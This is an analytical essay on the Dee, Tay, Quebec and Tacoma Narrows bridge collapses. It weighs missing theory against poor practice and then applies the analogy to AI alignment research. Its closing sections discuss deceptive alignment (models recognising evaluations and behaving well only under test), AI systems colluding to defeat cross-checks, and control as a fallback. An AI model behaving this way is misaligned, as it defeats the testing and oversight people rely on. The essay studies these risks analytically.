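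Other engineers had a chance to stop Moisseiff in two reviews. Three engineers who examined the design for the state reported on 31 August 1938 that they had not had time to check the stresses but had full confidence in him. They acknowledged that the span was uniquely narrow but were not concerned, because by deflection theory the only limit on narrowness was how far the deck could bow sideways without frightening drivers. About six-sevenths of the cable tension came from the bridge's own weight, which made the bridge stiff by the theory's standards. They cited the George Washington Bridge as proof that such a bridge hardly needed a truss, and added that the Tacoma span could safely have been longer.

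T. L. Condron, who reviewed the plans separately, was more worried. He admitted that he was not qualified to check the design of a long suspension bridge, but he could see that nobody had built one so narrow. He went to the University of California at Berkeley, where researchers had tested models of suspension bridges, and asked Professor R. E. Davis about the narrow design. Davis was fairly confident that the sideways movement would not trouble anyone. In his report of September 1938, Condron concluded that the design was probably sound, but he still recommended seriously considering a wider deck. The state went ahead without widening it.

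Condron's doubts were sensible, but they do not show that the profession had the necessary knowledge, although critics often cite him as the man who saw the danger. He and Davis discussed how far the deck would bend under a steady load, a question that deflection theory could answer. The change he suggested was also small. Widening the roadway from 26 feet to 30 would have reduced the ratio of span to width from 72 to about 65, close to that of Eldridge's design, but it would have left the shallow girders in place, and the bridge would probably still have fallen.

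The reviewer test favours a failure of theory, since competent engineers looked at the drawings and did not find the fault. This evidence is weak, though, because the reviewers mostly relied on Moisseiff's reputation and so might have missed an ordinary mistake as well.

### Movement and remedies before the collapse

The deck began to move in the wind in the spring of 1940, while workmen were still building it. Moisseiff assured the contractors that the movement was not a problem. David Glenn, the PWA's engineer at the site, refused to recommend that the agency accept the finished bridge, because he thought the design had faults. The PWA accepted it anyway and, according to WSDOT, dismissed him when newspapers reported this in January 1941. His refusal was a warning, but it is unclear whether the faults he had in mind included the one that destroyed the bridge.

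Moisseiff told the state that two other bridges completed in 1939, the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge and the Deer Isle Bridge in Maine, had shown similar but smaller movements. He apparently had no suggestions for reducing them. This evidence came after the reviews of 1938, so it could not have influenced the original choice of girders, but it was available before the Tacoma bridge opened. It was also ambiguous, because the other two bridges were bouncing without serious damage. The Tacoma bridge did the same for four months, and the 1941 investigators found no evidence that the vertical motion had harmed its structure.

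The bridge's movement looked different to Eldridge before and after the collapse. While the bridge was standing, a newspaper reported his view that its bouncing was not dangerous and did not affect its strength. He said the design allowed the middle of the span to rise and fall by ten feet or more as the temperature changed, so a four-foot bounce put no strain on it. Two days after the collapse, he told reporters that state engineers had protested against the solid girders, which he called "sails". He had indeed objected to the cheaper design, but he evidently did not expect it to destroy the bridge.

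Nor did the state ignore the movement. It took several steps, some of them while construction was still going on:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Hydraulic buffers between the deck and the towers | The deck kept bouncing |
| Diagonal ties between the cables and the deck at mid-span | The deck kept bouncing, and the north tie gave way on the last morning |
| Cables holding the side spans down to concrete blocks | They snapped in the first windstorm |
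| Farquharson's tests on a 54-foot model of the bridge | He recommended either cutting holes in the girders or adding curved fairings to guide the wind around them |
| Fairings | The state ordered the steel in early November, just before the collapse |

The fairings might not have saved the bridge even if it had stood for a few more weeks. The 1941 investigators doubted that any such measure could have made up for the bridge's extreme flexibility, and they found some evidence that fairings would have made it less stable in torsion. Farquharson was trying to cure the bouncing, since that was the only trouble the bridge had shown, but the fairings might have brought on the twisting sooner.

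This is only partly a level 6 case, in which people fail to act on warnings. Moisseiff was too ready to reassure everyone, and the PWA overruled its own engineer. But the state commissioned research and acted on it, and officials closed the bridge once the twisting became severe. They had no theory from which they could have predicted that a bouncing deck might also twist, and that twisting was much more dangerous.

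### The replacement bridge and the theory that followed

Engineers built a safe bridge on the same site before anyone had a satisfactory theory of flutter in bridge decks. The state had a new design by October 1941, and Farquharson tested it in a wind tunnel over the next six years. War and a shortage of money delayed construction, and the bridge opened in October 1950. It has open trusses 33 feet deep, a wider, four-lane deck, and steel gratings in the roadway that let air through. The tests indicated that it would withstand winds of 127 miles per hour, and it is still in use.

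The profession as a whole took the same practical approach. In 1942 leading engineers formed an Advisory Board on the Investigation of Suspension Bridges, whose members included Farquharson and the three men who wrote the 1941 report. The board coordinated research on how these bridges behave in wind and, according to ASCE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridges*, continued until 1954.

This is evidence that the collapse could have been avoided without better theory. Deep trusses were an old technology, and engineers can detect flutter in a wind tunnel even if nobody can calculate it. But the tunnel tests were useful because engineers now knew what to look for. Before 1940 a designer could have tested a model for sideways deflection, as the researchers at Berkeley did, and learned nothing about twisting.

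Old practice alone might not have been enough either. WSDOT quotes an unnamed senior structural engineer as having no doubt that Eldridge's design would have been stable in the winds that destroyed Moisseiff's. That is probably right for a wind of 42 miles per hour. But the Golden Gate Bridge had trusses 25 feet deep, like Eldridge's design, and a deck wider for its length, and Scanlan reports that a model of a section of it twisted strongly in a wind tunnel in the 1950s. Its owners added horizontal bracing at the bottom of the trusses in about 1955, and Scanlan still considered its stability only marginally acceptable almost half a century later. Eldridge's bridge might have survived November 1940 but had trouble in a worse storm.

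A theory suited to bridge decks arrived between 1967 and 1971, mainly through work by Scanlan and his students. They began by imitating the theory of thin wings and found that it did not work for blunt shapes. They kept the form of its equations and replaced the calculated air forces with measured ones. In their early version, the moment M with which the wind twists each foot of the deck is:

M = ½ρU²B²(b₁h′ + b₂θ′ + b₃θ)

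Here ρ is the density of the air, U the wind speed, B the width of the deck, and h′ the speed at which the deck moves vertically. The coefficient of θ′, b₂, determines whether the wind adds to the damping of the twisting or reduces it. Engineers find b₁, b₂ and b₃ by moving a model in a wind tunnel, then calculate the wind speed at which the full bridge would start to flutter. Later versions use up to 18 coefficients. For a 1:100 model of Japan's Akashi-Kaikyo Bridge, the longest suspension bridge in the world when Scanlan was writing, two groups of researchers predicted the response to within 10 per cent.

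## Whether the four collapses share one pattern

The best-known argument that the four collapses share a cause comes from P. G. Sibly's University of London doctoral thesis, *The Prediction of Structural Failures*, and his 1977 article with his adviser, A. C. Walker. They thought that each engineer had followed the accepted design method and given his bridge the strength that method required, but that the bridges fell because of the "unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour" (quoted in Petroski, American Scientist, 2004).

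An effect that hardly matters in a small bridge can become decisive in a large one. In a hypothetical example, a designer uses a factor of safety of 2, so the expected load takes up half of a girder's strength. His method leaves out a second effect, which takes up 3 per cent of the strength of a 100-foot girder and grows with the cube of the span. At 200 feet the neglected effect takes up 24 per cent, and the girder still has 26 per cent to spare. At 300 feet it takes up 81 per cent, and the girder fails. The designer had no obvious warning at 200 feet, and that girder's success probably made him trust the method more.

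### A gap in the method and a lapse of memory

Sibly and Walker argued that the design methods left out an effect that had become important, and that engineers had forgotten what the methods were based on and where they stopped being valid. Readers can therefore quote the paper to blame either missing theory, using the passage on new behaviour, or bad practice, using the one on a designer who was "perhaps a little complacent".

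The same bridge can fail both from gaps in theory and from forgotten knowledge, but these causes call for different remedies. Engineers needed research, or at least a revealing test, to discover an effect nobody understood. A good textbook and a skeptical reviewer might have been enough to remind them of a method's limits that they had once known.

Petroski has emphasised both theory and practice. In 2004 he was worried about cable-stayed bridges, whose decks hang from straight cables running directly to the towers. He thought their engineering science would have a "fundamental gap" until someone fully understood how the wind makes them vibrate. In an article for the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC 2006), he argued that better theories could not eliminate bridge failures, because engineers would still be prone to hubris and complacency. Brady's paper on construction failures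 also emphasises practice. He concludes that human fallibility turns technical problems into catastrophes.

The claim about forgetting fits Tacoma Narrows best. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied earlier suspension bridges that the wind had destroyed, and stiffened his own with trusses and diagonal stays. *Errors in Structural Engineering* cites even earlier work, an 1841 paper by J. S. Russell on the vibration of suspension bridges. Brady reports that Sibly and Walker thought Roebling's precautions had worked so well that by the 1900s designers hardly considered the danger, and gradually left out the trusses and stays. Roebling had no theory of flutter, so later designers lost a practical precaution and the reason for it, rather than a theory.

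Sibly and Walker suggested that a "communication gap" between generations of engineers might explain such forgetting. Moisseiff fits this idea fairly well, because Roebling died before he was born. But the theory whose limits Moisseiff exceeded was one he had used since the Manhattan Bridge of 1909, so he was in a good position to know what it assumed.

The other three designs fit the pattern less well. Engineers had been using trussed girders for only sixteen years when the Dee Bridge fell, too short a time for a new generation to have replaced the old one. Bouch had built better piers himself at Belah. The Quebec Bridge would have exceeded the span of the Forth Bridge, an earlier cantilever. Cooper, who approved the Quebec design, was about a year older than Benjamin Baker, who helped design the Forth Bridge.

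### The four bridges side by side

Quebec, like the Dee, is hard to classify partly because it is hard to separate missing knowledge from a thin safety margin. The collapse began when a bottom chord buckled. The chord was a column made of several steel plates tied together by light diagonal bars, called latticing, which were too weak to make the plates act as one. The bridge was also much heavier than Peter Szlapka, who designed the chords, had assumed, and he could have found this out by recalculating its weight. Engineers had noticed bends in some chords in the weeks before the collapse, but work continued while they argued about what the bends meant.

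The Royal Commission on the Quebec collapse, which reported in 1908, blamed errors of judgment by Szlapka and Cooper. It also concluded that engineers did not know enough about large steel columns to design such a bridge economically, although they could have built a safe one with considerably more metal.

The table applies the six-level scale and the counterfactual test to each bridge.

| Bridge | Level on the scale | What engineers had in print or in use | What better theory would have changed | What better practice would have changed |
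|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dee | 4 if the girder cracked, close to 1 if it buckled; 6 for the earlier warnings | A rule limiting loads to a third or a quarter of the breaking weight, but no theory of sideways buckling in beams | It could have prevented buckling, but preventing a crack did not require it | A proper margin would probably have prevented a crack, and a realistic test might have revealed buckling |
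| Tay | 2 for the wind allowance, 4 for the joints, 5 for the castings, 6 for the loose ties | Wind allowances of 50 to 55 pounds per square foot abroad | Very little | A foreign wind allowance would probably have saved the bridge, and sound bracing alone might have |
| Quebec | Close to 1 for the latticing, 4 for the dead load, 6 for the bent chords | Ordinary methods of calculating a bridge's weight, but too little knowledge of large steel columns | Designers could have given the chords adequate latticing | Recalculating the weight would have shown how thin the margin was, and stopping work could have saved lives |
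| Tacoma Narrows | 1 for calculating flutter, 2 for wind-tunnel methods, partly 6 | Flutter theory for thin wings, but none that suited a blunt deck | It could have shown that the deck was unstable | Better workmanship would have changed nothing, but deep trusses would probably have survived that wind |

Tacoma Narrows fits Sibly and Walker's description closely, and so does the Dee if its girder buckled. Quebec fits reasonably well, though the error in its dead load was an ordinary mistake. James Sutherland, whom Petroski quotes, blamed the Dee collapse on "group myopia" among the most distinguished engineers of the day. When a whole profession misses something, it is hard to call that either ignorance or negligence.

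The Tay Bridge fits Sibly and Walker's pattern badly. Petroski notes that none of its spans exceeded contemporary experience, although the bridge as a whole was the longest in the world. Adding spans of a familiar size does not weaken any one pier, so the bridge's total length cannot explain the collapse. Bouch did put heavier wind loads on his piers by lengthening the high spans, and a defender of Sibly and Walker could argue that this changed wind from a minor factor to a decisive one. But French and American engineers already allowed for wind. The bridge also had tapered bolt holes and joints that worked loose within months, and neither defect came from the accepted design method.

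Engineers could probably have prevented all four collapses by using more metal, without any new theory. The investigators of 1908 and 1941 both wrote that the profession could already build safe bridges of the type that had failed, at a higher cost. This only partly supports those who blame practice, because engineers also had to know where the metal should go. At Quebec, the latticing needed strengthening, and extra steel in the roadway would have increased the load on the chords.

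The labels in the Bridge Failure Database don't show a common cause either. It lists "Limited knowledge" as the cause for the Dee and Tacoma Narrows, "Design error" for Quebec and "Natural hazard (Wind)" for the Tay. These labels are only rough guides. The Tay entry gives 90 deaths, but the inquiry estimated that 74 or 75 people were aboard. The Bridge Owners' Forum, which hosts the database, describes the data as mostly brief descriptions and statistics rather than in-depth analyses.

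### How Sibly and Walker chose their cases

Sibly chose collapses that fitted his subject. He wrote that his research was "mainly concerned with the prediction of one class of structural failure", meaning failures that happen when engineers extend existing methods to new situations. Cases selected this way can show how such a failure develops, but they can't show how common it is or that extending a method usually leads to collapse.

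Brady's figure of 143 accidents makes the pattern look like the result of a large survey. The number probably comes from D. W. Smith's *Bridge Failures*, which appeared in the same journal in 1976. Later writers on flood damage cite Smith's survey as covering 143 failures, and Sibly and Walker are very unlikely to have independently assembled a list of the same length. The database cites Smith for the Dee and Quebec, so those two were presumably on his list. If Sibly and Walker picked their cases from it, the four bridges and the two box-girder bridges they added made up about 4 per cent of the total.

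Testing the pattern also requires a comparison with bridges that went beyond precedent and did not collapse. Petroski's *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012) reports Sibly's finding that each failure occurred at a time when spans were getting longer, bridges were getting more slender, confidence in analysis was growing or factors of safety were falling. Almost every ambitious bridge is built under at least one of these conditions. The George Washington Bridge opened with almost twice the span of any earlier suspension bridge and almost no stiffening truss, and it still stands.

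Petroski explains such successes by saying that engineers are careful with new types of bridge, working from fundamentals and taking little for granted. Success then makes designers bolder until something fails, and the failure makes them careful again. This is plausible, and Stephenson's work supports it, since he tested the Menai tubes thoroughly but took much less trouble over the familiar-looking Dee girders. But the George Washington Bridge was a bold extension of a mature type, and it stood. Anyone who uses Petroski's explanation also needs a way to tell caution from complacency before knowing whether the bridge stood.

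### What usually brings bridges down

Most bridges fall for more ordinary reasons. *Analysis of Recent Bridge Failures in the United States* (2003) covers more than 500 failures between 1989 and 2000. Floods and scour, the washing away of the bed around a bridge's foundations, caused almost 53 per cent of them, and overloading and collisions caused another 20 per cent. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* reports that, in the same survey, design errors were the primary cause of only 2.6 per cent and construction errors of 0.6 per cent. Even if every design error had involved an effect unknown to science, such effects would account for only about one failure in forty.

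Other surveys also attribute many bridge failures to water. Later writers cite Smith as finding that floods and moving foundations caused about half of the 143 failures he studied. JBA Trust's *Flood and scour failure at railway assets 1846 to 2013* (2016) identifies 138 flood-related failures of railway bridges or culverts in Britain. Engineers do not need an unknown type of behaviour to explain these failures, although they may still find it difficult to predict how deep a particular flood will scour.

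These figures are less informative about record-breaking bridges. The American bridges that failed were 52.5 years old on average, whereas the four classic bridges fell before opening or within two years of it. A great flood in 1993 also raised the share of failures caused by water. Surveys also depend on which failures people record. The blogger happypontist (2010) found that a book listing at least 440 bridge failures was particularly short on floods. Engineers Ireland relays the suggestion that New York State appeared to have so many failures partly because its officials kept better records.

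Surveys that classify failures by human error give a different picture from those that classify them by physical cause. Matousek and Schneider's Swiss survey, the source of the claim that human error causes 80 to 90 per cent of structural failures, covered 800 cases in which 504 people died, according to the forum post *Human Error Causes Most Engineering Disasters*. It included structures of all kinds. For cases where an engineer was at fault, engineers usually quote a breakdown that attributes 36 per cent to "insufficient knowledge" and 7 per cent to an "objectively unknown situation". Only the 7 per cent clearly resembles a failure of theory, because an engineer can lack knowledge that is in every textbook.

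Contemporaries of Bouch also blamed practice for most collapses. The 1887 book *Bridge Disasters in America* estimated that at least forty bridges fell in the United States every year, nearly all because of defects that an efficient inspection system would easily have detected. In 1876, an iron truss bridge at Ashtabula, Ohio, gave way under a train and 89 people died. Aldrich (1999) calls the collapse the worst railroad disaster of the century and says the bridge simply lacked strength. Ashtabula killed more people than any of the four classic collapses, but Sibly and Walker left it out of their series.

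### The 30-year cycle

Sibly and Walker also noticed that the collapses they studied came about 30 years apart. The four classic ones happened in 1847, 1879, 1907 and 1940, and several steel box-girder bridges failed around 1970. Sibly and Walker offered this pattern as a point for discussion and admitted that it might be a coincidence, but Petroski used it to make forecasts.

A box girder is a long, hollow beam made of thin steel plates. Two box-girder bridges, the Milford Haven Bridge in Wales and the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne, collapsed during construction in 1970. The Bridge Failure Database also lists box-girder failures in Vienna in 1969, Koblenz in 1971 and Zeulenroda in 1973. Five failures of one type of bridge in five years are better evidence of a shared weakness than any single collapse.

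Brady attributes the Milford Haven and West Gate collapses to slight distortions in the plates and stresses left by welding, which made the plates buckle. The distortions and stresses depended partly on how accurately the builders worked, so engineers needed both a better theory of plates and limits on how far a plate could depart from flat. According to the Institution of Structural Engineers, the British inquiry proposed radically new rules for design and workmanship. The inquiry's chairman, Alec Merrison, warned that no set of rules could guarantee against "stupidity, carelessness or incompetence".

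The even spacing is less impressive than it looks because Sibly and Walker selected the dates. If the first and last years were fixed and the other three placed at random between them, all four gaps would fall between 28 and 33 years only about once in 4,000 tries. But the database lists bridge failures in 75 of the 124 years from 1847 to 1970, so there are many dates to choose from. Angers in France (1850), Ashtabula (1876), Heidelberg (1905), Sandö in Sweden (1939) and the Silver Bridge (1967) form a similar series, with gaps of 26, 29, 34 and 28 years, and those bridges have no obvious connection. Sibly and Walker did have a particular kind of failure in mind, which limited their choice, but their definition was loose enough to include the Tay, so many other failures could also have qualified.

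In 1993 Petroski predicted that a cable-stayed bridge would probably be the next major failure, around 2000. He had good reasons to worry. Engineers had intended the type for spans of up to 1,200 feet, but by the 1990s spans were approaching 3,000. Cables were vibrating unexpectedly, often in the rain. At the Dongting Lake Bridge in China, cables ten inches thick swung by as much as four feet.

The predicted collapse did not come. Petroski wrote in 2004 that no completed cable-stayed bridge had yet failed catastrophically. That excludes the New Haengju Bridge, a cable-stayed bridge in Seoul that the database lists as having collapsed during construction in 1992. But Quebec, Milford Haven and West Gate were also unfinished when they collapsed, so excluding unfinished bridges would remove two of the five dates the cycle is based on.

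Engineers may have avoided a collapse by responding to the vibrations. Without fully understanding the aerodynamics, they tied cables together, added ridges to break up the flow of rainwater, and installed dampers. At Dongting Lake they fitted a damper to one cable, saw that it stayed still while its neighbours swayed, and fitted dampers to the rest. Petroski worried that such repairs were making engineers overconfident, but the repairs also show that a profession can act on warnings before it has a complete theory.

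Petroski then suggested that footbridges had continued the cycle. The Passerelle Solferino in Paris swayed on its opening day in 1999, and London's Millennium Bridge closed three days after opening in June 2000. Designers had allowed for the vertical force of footsteps but not the smaller sideways force, which alternates at half the rate of the steps, close to the frequency at which these decks naturally swayed. The swaying is a good example of a minor effect becoming decisive, though neither bridge collapsed. Engineers fixed the Millennium Bridge with dampers.

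The footbridges also raise the same question of what counts as available knowledge. Crowds had made the Auckland Harbour Bridge sway sideways in 1975 and the Golden Gate Bridge in 1987, but footbridge engineers had generally treated such cases as anomalies. A trade report, Bridge Design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000), attributed the sway to a "previously unrecognised" phenomenon. The Paris designers tested their bridge before it opened by having 150 people dance on it to a beat, but the test did not reveal the problem.

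Counting the footbridges as a success for the forecast means changing both the type of bridge and the meaning of failure. The forecast date has also been flexible. After the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, Petroski said that 2007 "might still be in the range", according to Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of*. He later excluded that collapse because its cause was undersized connecting plates, not a new type of behaviour. Excluding it was sound, but it shows how much the cycle depends on decisions made after each collapse.

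Petroski's forecast puts the next major failure at about 2030, and Brady reports that he still considered cable-stayed bridges the most likely to fail. *Bridge Failure*, a page by the United Nations disaster-risk office (UNDRR), estimates that an average of between 87 and 222 bridges collapse each year in the United States alone. A large bridge will therefore probably fall around 2030 whether or not the cycle is real. The forecast would deserve some credit if that bridge were cable-stayed and fell because of an effect that its accepted design method had left out.

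## The argument from the collapses to a need for alignment theory

Some AI researchers have argued from bridge failures that alignment needs theory, though apparently not from these four collapses. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) write that about a quarter of bridges from the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that deeper theoretical understanding later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. They use this to argue that tests alone cannot show an advanced AI system to be safe. They want developers to supply a mathematical guarantee with three parts: a world model describing how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defining the acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the system against the specification.

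An argument from the four classic collapses would go roughly like this. It is a reconstruction, not a summary of anyone's text:

1. The bridges fell because their designers carried a proven method beyond the range in which it worked.
2. The designers lacked a theory that would have told them where that range ended.
3. Better practice would not have saved the bridges.
4. More capable AI systems will likewise leave the range in which developers have tested their methods.
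5. People may be unable to repair a serious failure there, whereas they can replace a bridge.

Therefore, developers need a theory of alignment before they build such systems.

Premises 4 and 5 would be a strong reason for caution even without the bridge collapses. The collapses matter mainly for premise 3, because they are supposed to show that careful practice cannot replace theory. Premise 1 fits Tacoma Narrows and Quebec better than the Tay, and it fits the Dee only if the girder buckled.

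### Did a quarter of bridges collapse?

Dalrymple and colleagues took the figure of a quarter from David McCullough's history of the Brooklyn Bridge. McCullough wrote that about forty bridges a year fell in the 1870s, or roughly one for every four built. The fallen bridges could have been of any age, so the figure does not mean that a quarter of new bridges fell within ten years.

The ratio also looks wrong. If forty collapses a year were a quarter of the bridges built, American builders would have built only 160 a year. Aldrich (1999), in *Engineering Success and Disaster*, reproduces Theodore Cooper's 1889 estimate that American railways alone had about 39,700 bridges longer than 20 feet. At 160 a year, those would have taken almost 250 years to build.

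Aldrich calculates that one iron railway bridge in 4,445 failed each year in 1888–89, and one wooden bridge in 726. Over a decade, that is about 0.2 per cent of iron bridges and 1.4 per cent of wooden ones. The true rates were higher, because the figures leave out some failures, such as washouts that involved no train. But the 0.2 per cent for iron bridges was already below the 0.4 per cent that Dalrymple and colleagues credit to later theory.

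Cheap construction and poor management also mattered more than a lack of theory in the collapses of American railway bridges. Aldrich finds that these bridges seldom fell simply because a train was too heavy for them. Engineers had published methods for calculating the forces in a truss since the 1840s, but some builders ignored them. The top chord of the Ashtabula bridge had a factor of safety of 1.6, when good practice required at least five, and it consisted of five separate beams with nothing joining them. Cooper, who approved the design of the Quebec Bridge three decades after the Ashtabula collapse, wrote that the collapse "taught us nothing that we did not know before".

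These bridge collapses are a reason to make builders use the theory they already have. Alignment researchers who call for theory are in a different position, because they think the theory they need does not exist yet.

### Olah's range of difficulty

How much theory alignment needs depends partly on how hard the problem is. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew a graph comparing how hard alignment might be with the difficulty of other problems. The steam engine, which engineers improved largely by trial and error, is near the easy end. The Apollo Moon landings are further along, followed by P versus NP, a mathematical question that nobody has answered in half a century. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* distinguishes several versions of the hardest possibility, that alignment is impossible.

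Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that developers are in the "steam engine world" if they only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect. He does not expect them to fail in that case. But he considers Apollo-level difficulty quite possible, because he thinks current systems have not yet presented the hard parts of the problem. People can still read what a system has done and judge whether it was acceptable. They will lose that source of correction once the work is too complex for anyone to check. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, agrees that the field is still working "on easy mode", according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

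Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are much more pessimistic. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares alignment research to alchemy, because developers grow AI systems through training and have no science that predicts the result. They expect that this training will produce systems with preferences very unlike ours, and that these systems would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Yudkowsky has written that he is not asking for provable alignment or complete certainty. He thinks present techniques fall short of even a far looser standard.

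*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, objects that they present neither clear premises nor a theory testable against data. The objection has some force, because if nobody can predict how advanced AI will behave, a confident prediction of disaster needs other support. The paper does not accept an analogy with evolution as that support.

Olah's range measures difficulty, which is not the same as a lack of theory. The Apollo engineers already had the physics they needed to reach the Moon, so someone could think alignment is as hard as Apollo and still believe that it mostly needs money, discipline and testing.

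The steam engine is also an odd example of an easy problem. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use it in *You Are What You Eat* to argue against relying on trial and error. They say that as engineers raised pressures and temperatures, accidents killed people, governments investigated, and a theory of heat became necessary for safety. This probably gives theory too much credit, since inspection and better metal also made boilers safer. But they are right to warn that trial and error may work well at first and become dangerous as a technology advances.

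### Knowing which quantity needs the margin

Premise 3 is false as it stands, since engineers could probably have prevented all four collapses by using more metal. A defender of the argument can reply that extra metal helps only if the designer knows what to strengthen. *Bridge Disasters in America* describes a railway bridge at Tariffville that depended on iron rods. Traffic could put a stress of 22,000 pounds per square inch on the rods, and in tests after the collapse they broke at 47,560:

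factor of safety against breaking = 47,560 ÷ 22,000 = 2.2

But iron stretches permanently once the stress passes its elastic limit, which for these rods was only 19,000:

factor of safety against permanent stretching = 19,000 ÷ 22,000 = 0.9

The book's author, George Vose, considered the second figure the true margin. An engineer who knew only the first would have thought the rods more than twice as strong as necessary.

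Tacoma Narrows had the same problem on a larger scale, with an adequate margin against static loads but none against flutter. Deeper solid girders would have stiffened the deck but also given the wind a larger surface to act on.

Still, a designer can get some protection against unknown effects by staying close to the proportions of bridges that have stood. A rule against increasing the ratio of span to girder depth by more than a tenth at a time would have ruled out Moisseiff's design, which raised it by two-thirds, and he could have followed the rule without understanding flutter. Someone would have had to guess that this ratio was worth limiting, but that is much easier than developing an aerodynamic theory.

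A weaker version of premise 3 is therefore easier to defend. Good practice can make up for missing theory when engineers add a safety margin to the right quantity or test under the right conditions, but without theory they may need luck to do either.

Premise 2 has a different weakness. Moisseiff did have a mathematical theory, deflection theory, which worked well for the loads it covered and made him and his reviewers overconfident. If engineers in 1938 had given a verifier deflection theory as its world model, the verifier would have passed the Tacoma bridge. Dalrymple and colleagues try to guard against this by requiring the world model to cover every relevant effect and, where feasible, to overestimate the danger. But nobody designing the bridge would have known to include flutter. A mathematical guarantee for an AI system could have a similar gap.

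### What would count as adding metal to an AI system

For a few hazards, AI developers can add a safety margin as bridge designers do. Koen Holtman, in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), proposes safety factors for an AI agent that acts in the physical world, such as a safety zone of five metres. He also asks how a bridge designer knows that a safety factor of 3 is enough. Designers can allow for variation in the strength of steel, which stays within a range around its average. Feedback is harder to allow for, as when the wind sets a deck oscillating or people on a bridge react to its movement. Holtman expects feedback to be harder still to handle in AI systems that learn by interacting with people.

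For alignment in general, the closest equivalent to a margin is probably what Hubinger calls a "buffer" around the training goal. Something in a complex training process will always push the system towards bad behaviour, so he wants developers to make good behaviour stable enough, and consistent enough with the rest of the training, to withstand those pushes.

But nobody can measure this buffer. Szlapka could have recalculated the weight of the Quebec Bridge and seen how much of his margin it had used up. An AI developer has no comparable calculation for checking whether a new round of training has reduced the buffer from 3 to 1.1.

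Developers can also use several safeguards at once, so that one catches what another misses. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two safeguards each fail at most once in *n* cases, and fail independently, both will fail together at most once in *n*² cases. Two safeguards that each miss one dangerous action in 100 would then let through one in 10,000. But if half of each safeguard's misses come from a shared weakness, about one in 200 will get past both.

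*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques with seven ways they could fail, to see how much the techniques share the same weaknesses. Two possible shared weaknesses are that AI systems may collude, which could defeat any technique that uses one system to check another, and that companies may be unwilling to pay extra for safety. The Tay Bridge also had a shared weakness. Each pier had many ties, but the same foundry had cast every lug with the same tapered hole, so the extra ties protected the bridge less than you would expect from their number.

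Engineers who cannot strengthen a bridge can instead reduce the load on it, for example with a speed limit. The AI counterpart is called control, which means limiting the harm a system could do even if it is misaligned. Hubinger regards control as a second layer of defence that would work at least up to some level of capability. Like a speed limit, control has to be enforced, and the railway let its drivers exceed the limit on the Tay Bridge.

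### Systems that leave the tested range

Few people doubt that more capable AI will meet situations that no test included. The disagreement over premise 4 is about whether good behaviour in the tests will carry over to those situations.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a driverless car covers a million miles without its safety driver intervening, this suggests that it fails less than once in a million miles. That is generous, because a car that fails once in a million miles on average would still have a 37 per cent chance of covering that distance without a failure. It would take about three million miles for that chance to fall to 5 per cent. The result also holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to driverless cars.

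Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues explain why good test results may not carry over. Two AI systems can perform equally well on all their training examples but work differently inside, and so behave differently in new situations. Training may even favour the wrong one. Suppose a simple solution does what the developers intend in most cases, while a more complex solution does so in all of them. In singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, the simple solution wins for as long as:

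n ÷ log n < extra complexity of the complex solution ÷ extra error of the simple one

Here *n* is the number of training examples. With invented values of 50 for the extra complexity and 0.001 for the extra error, in the theory's units, the complex solution replaces the simpler one only after about 670,000 examples.

This is a small piece of the kind of theory its supporters want. It predicts where behaviour will change, as Euler's formula does for a slender column. But Watanabe proved it for Bayesian inference, which updates probabilities as data arrive, and developers train large systems by a different procedure. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments in which small models also moved from a simpler solution to a more complex one. Developers cannot use Watanabe's formula to find out which solution they have, or whether the simple one is dangerous. In this example, they could also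 solve the problem by collecting more data.

A test of an AI system can also mislead because the system, unlike a bridge, might detect the test and behave well only during it. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this possibility under the name "deceptive alignment". In 2025, Hubinger saw signs that models were getting better at recognising evaluations.

The risk of training against tests is a better reason to want alignment theory than anything in the history of bridges. If AI developers train away every fault that their tests reveal, the remaining faults may be the ones that tests cannot find. Bridge tests could mislead too, as the foundry's test of the Dee girders may have done, but engineers could correct that by making the test more realistic.

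In other ways, AI is much easier to test than a bridge. Developers can copy a system, run it thousands of times, return it to an earlier state and look at every number inside it. Hubinger hopes that interpretability, the study of what those numbers do, will reveal misalignment that doesn't show in a system's behaviour. He argues that a more capable model may be better at behaving well in a test, but is not clearly better at avoiding thoughts about doing so.

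Vose wanted something similar for bridges. He thought a load test was worthless unless engineers also checked whether the load had overstrained any part of the bridge. One company tested a new highway bridge, which held, but less than ten years later it collapsed under no more than half the test load.

Hubinger also recommends "model organisms", AI systems that researchers deliberately make misaligned so that they can practise detecting and correcting the fault. They are a little like the section models engineers used after Tacoma Narrows, which showed flutter in a wind tunnel long before anyone could calculate it for a real deck. The parallel is imperfect because a model deck obeys the same laws of motion as a full-sized one, but nobody knows whether deliberate misalignment resembles the kind that might arise by itself.

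### When the first failure may be the last

After each of the four collapses, the world's other bridges were still standing and engineers could study the failure. Yudkowsky's main objection to learning about AI this way is that developers have to succeed on the "first critical try", because a misaligned system powerful enough to kill everyone would leave nobody to learn from the mistake.

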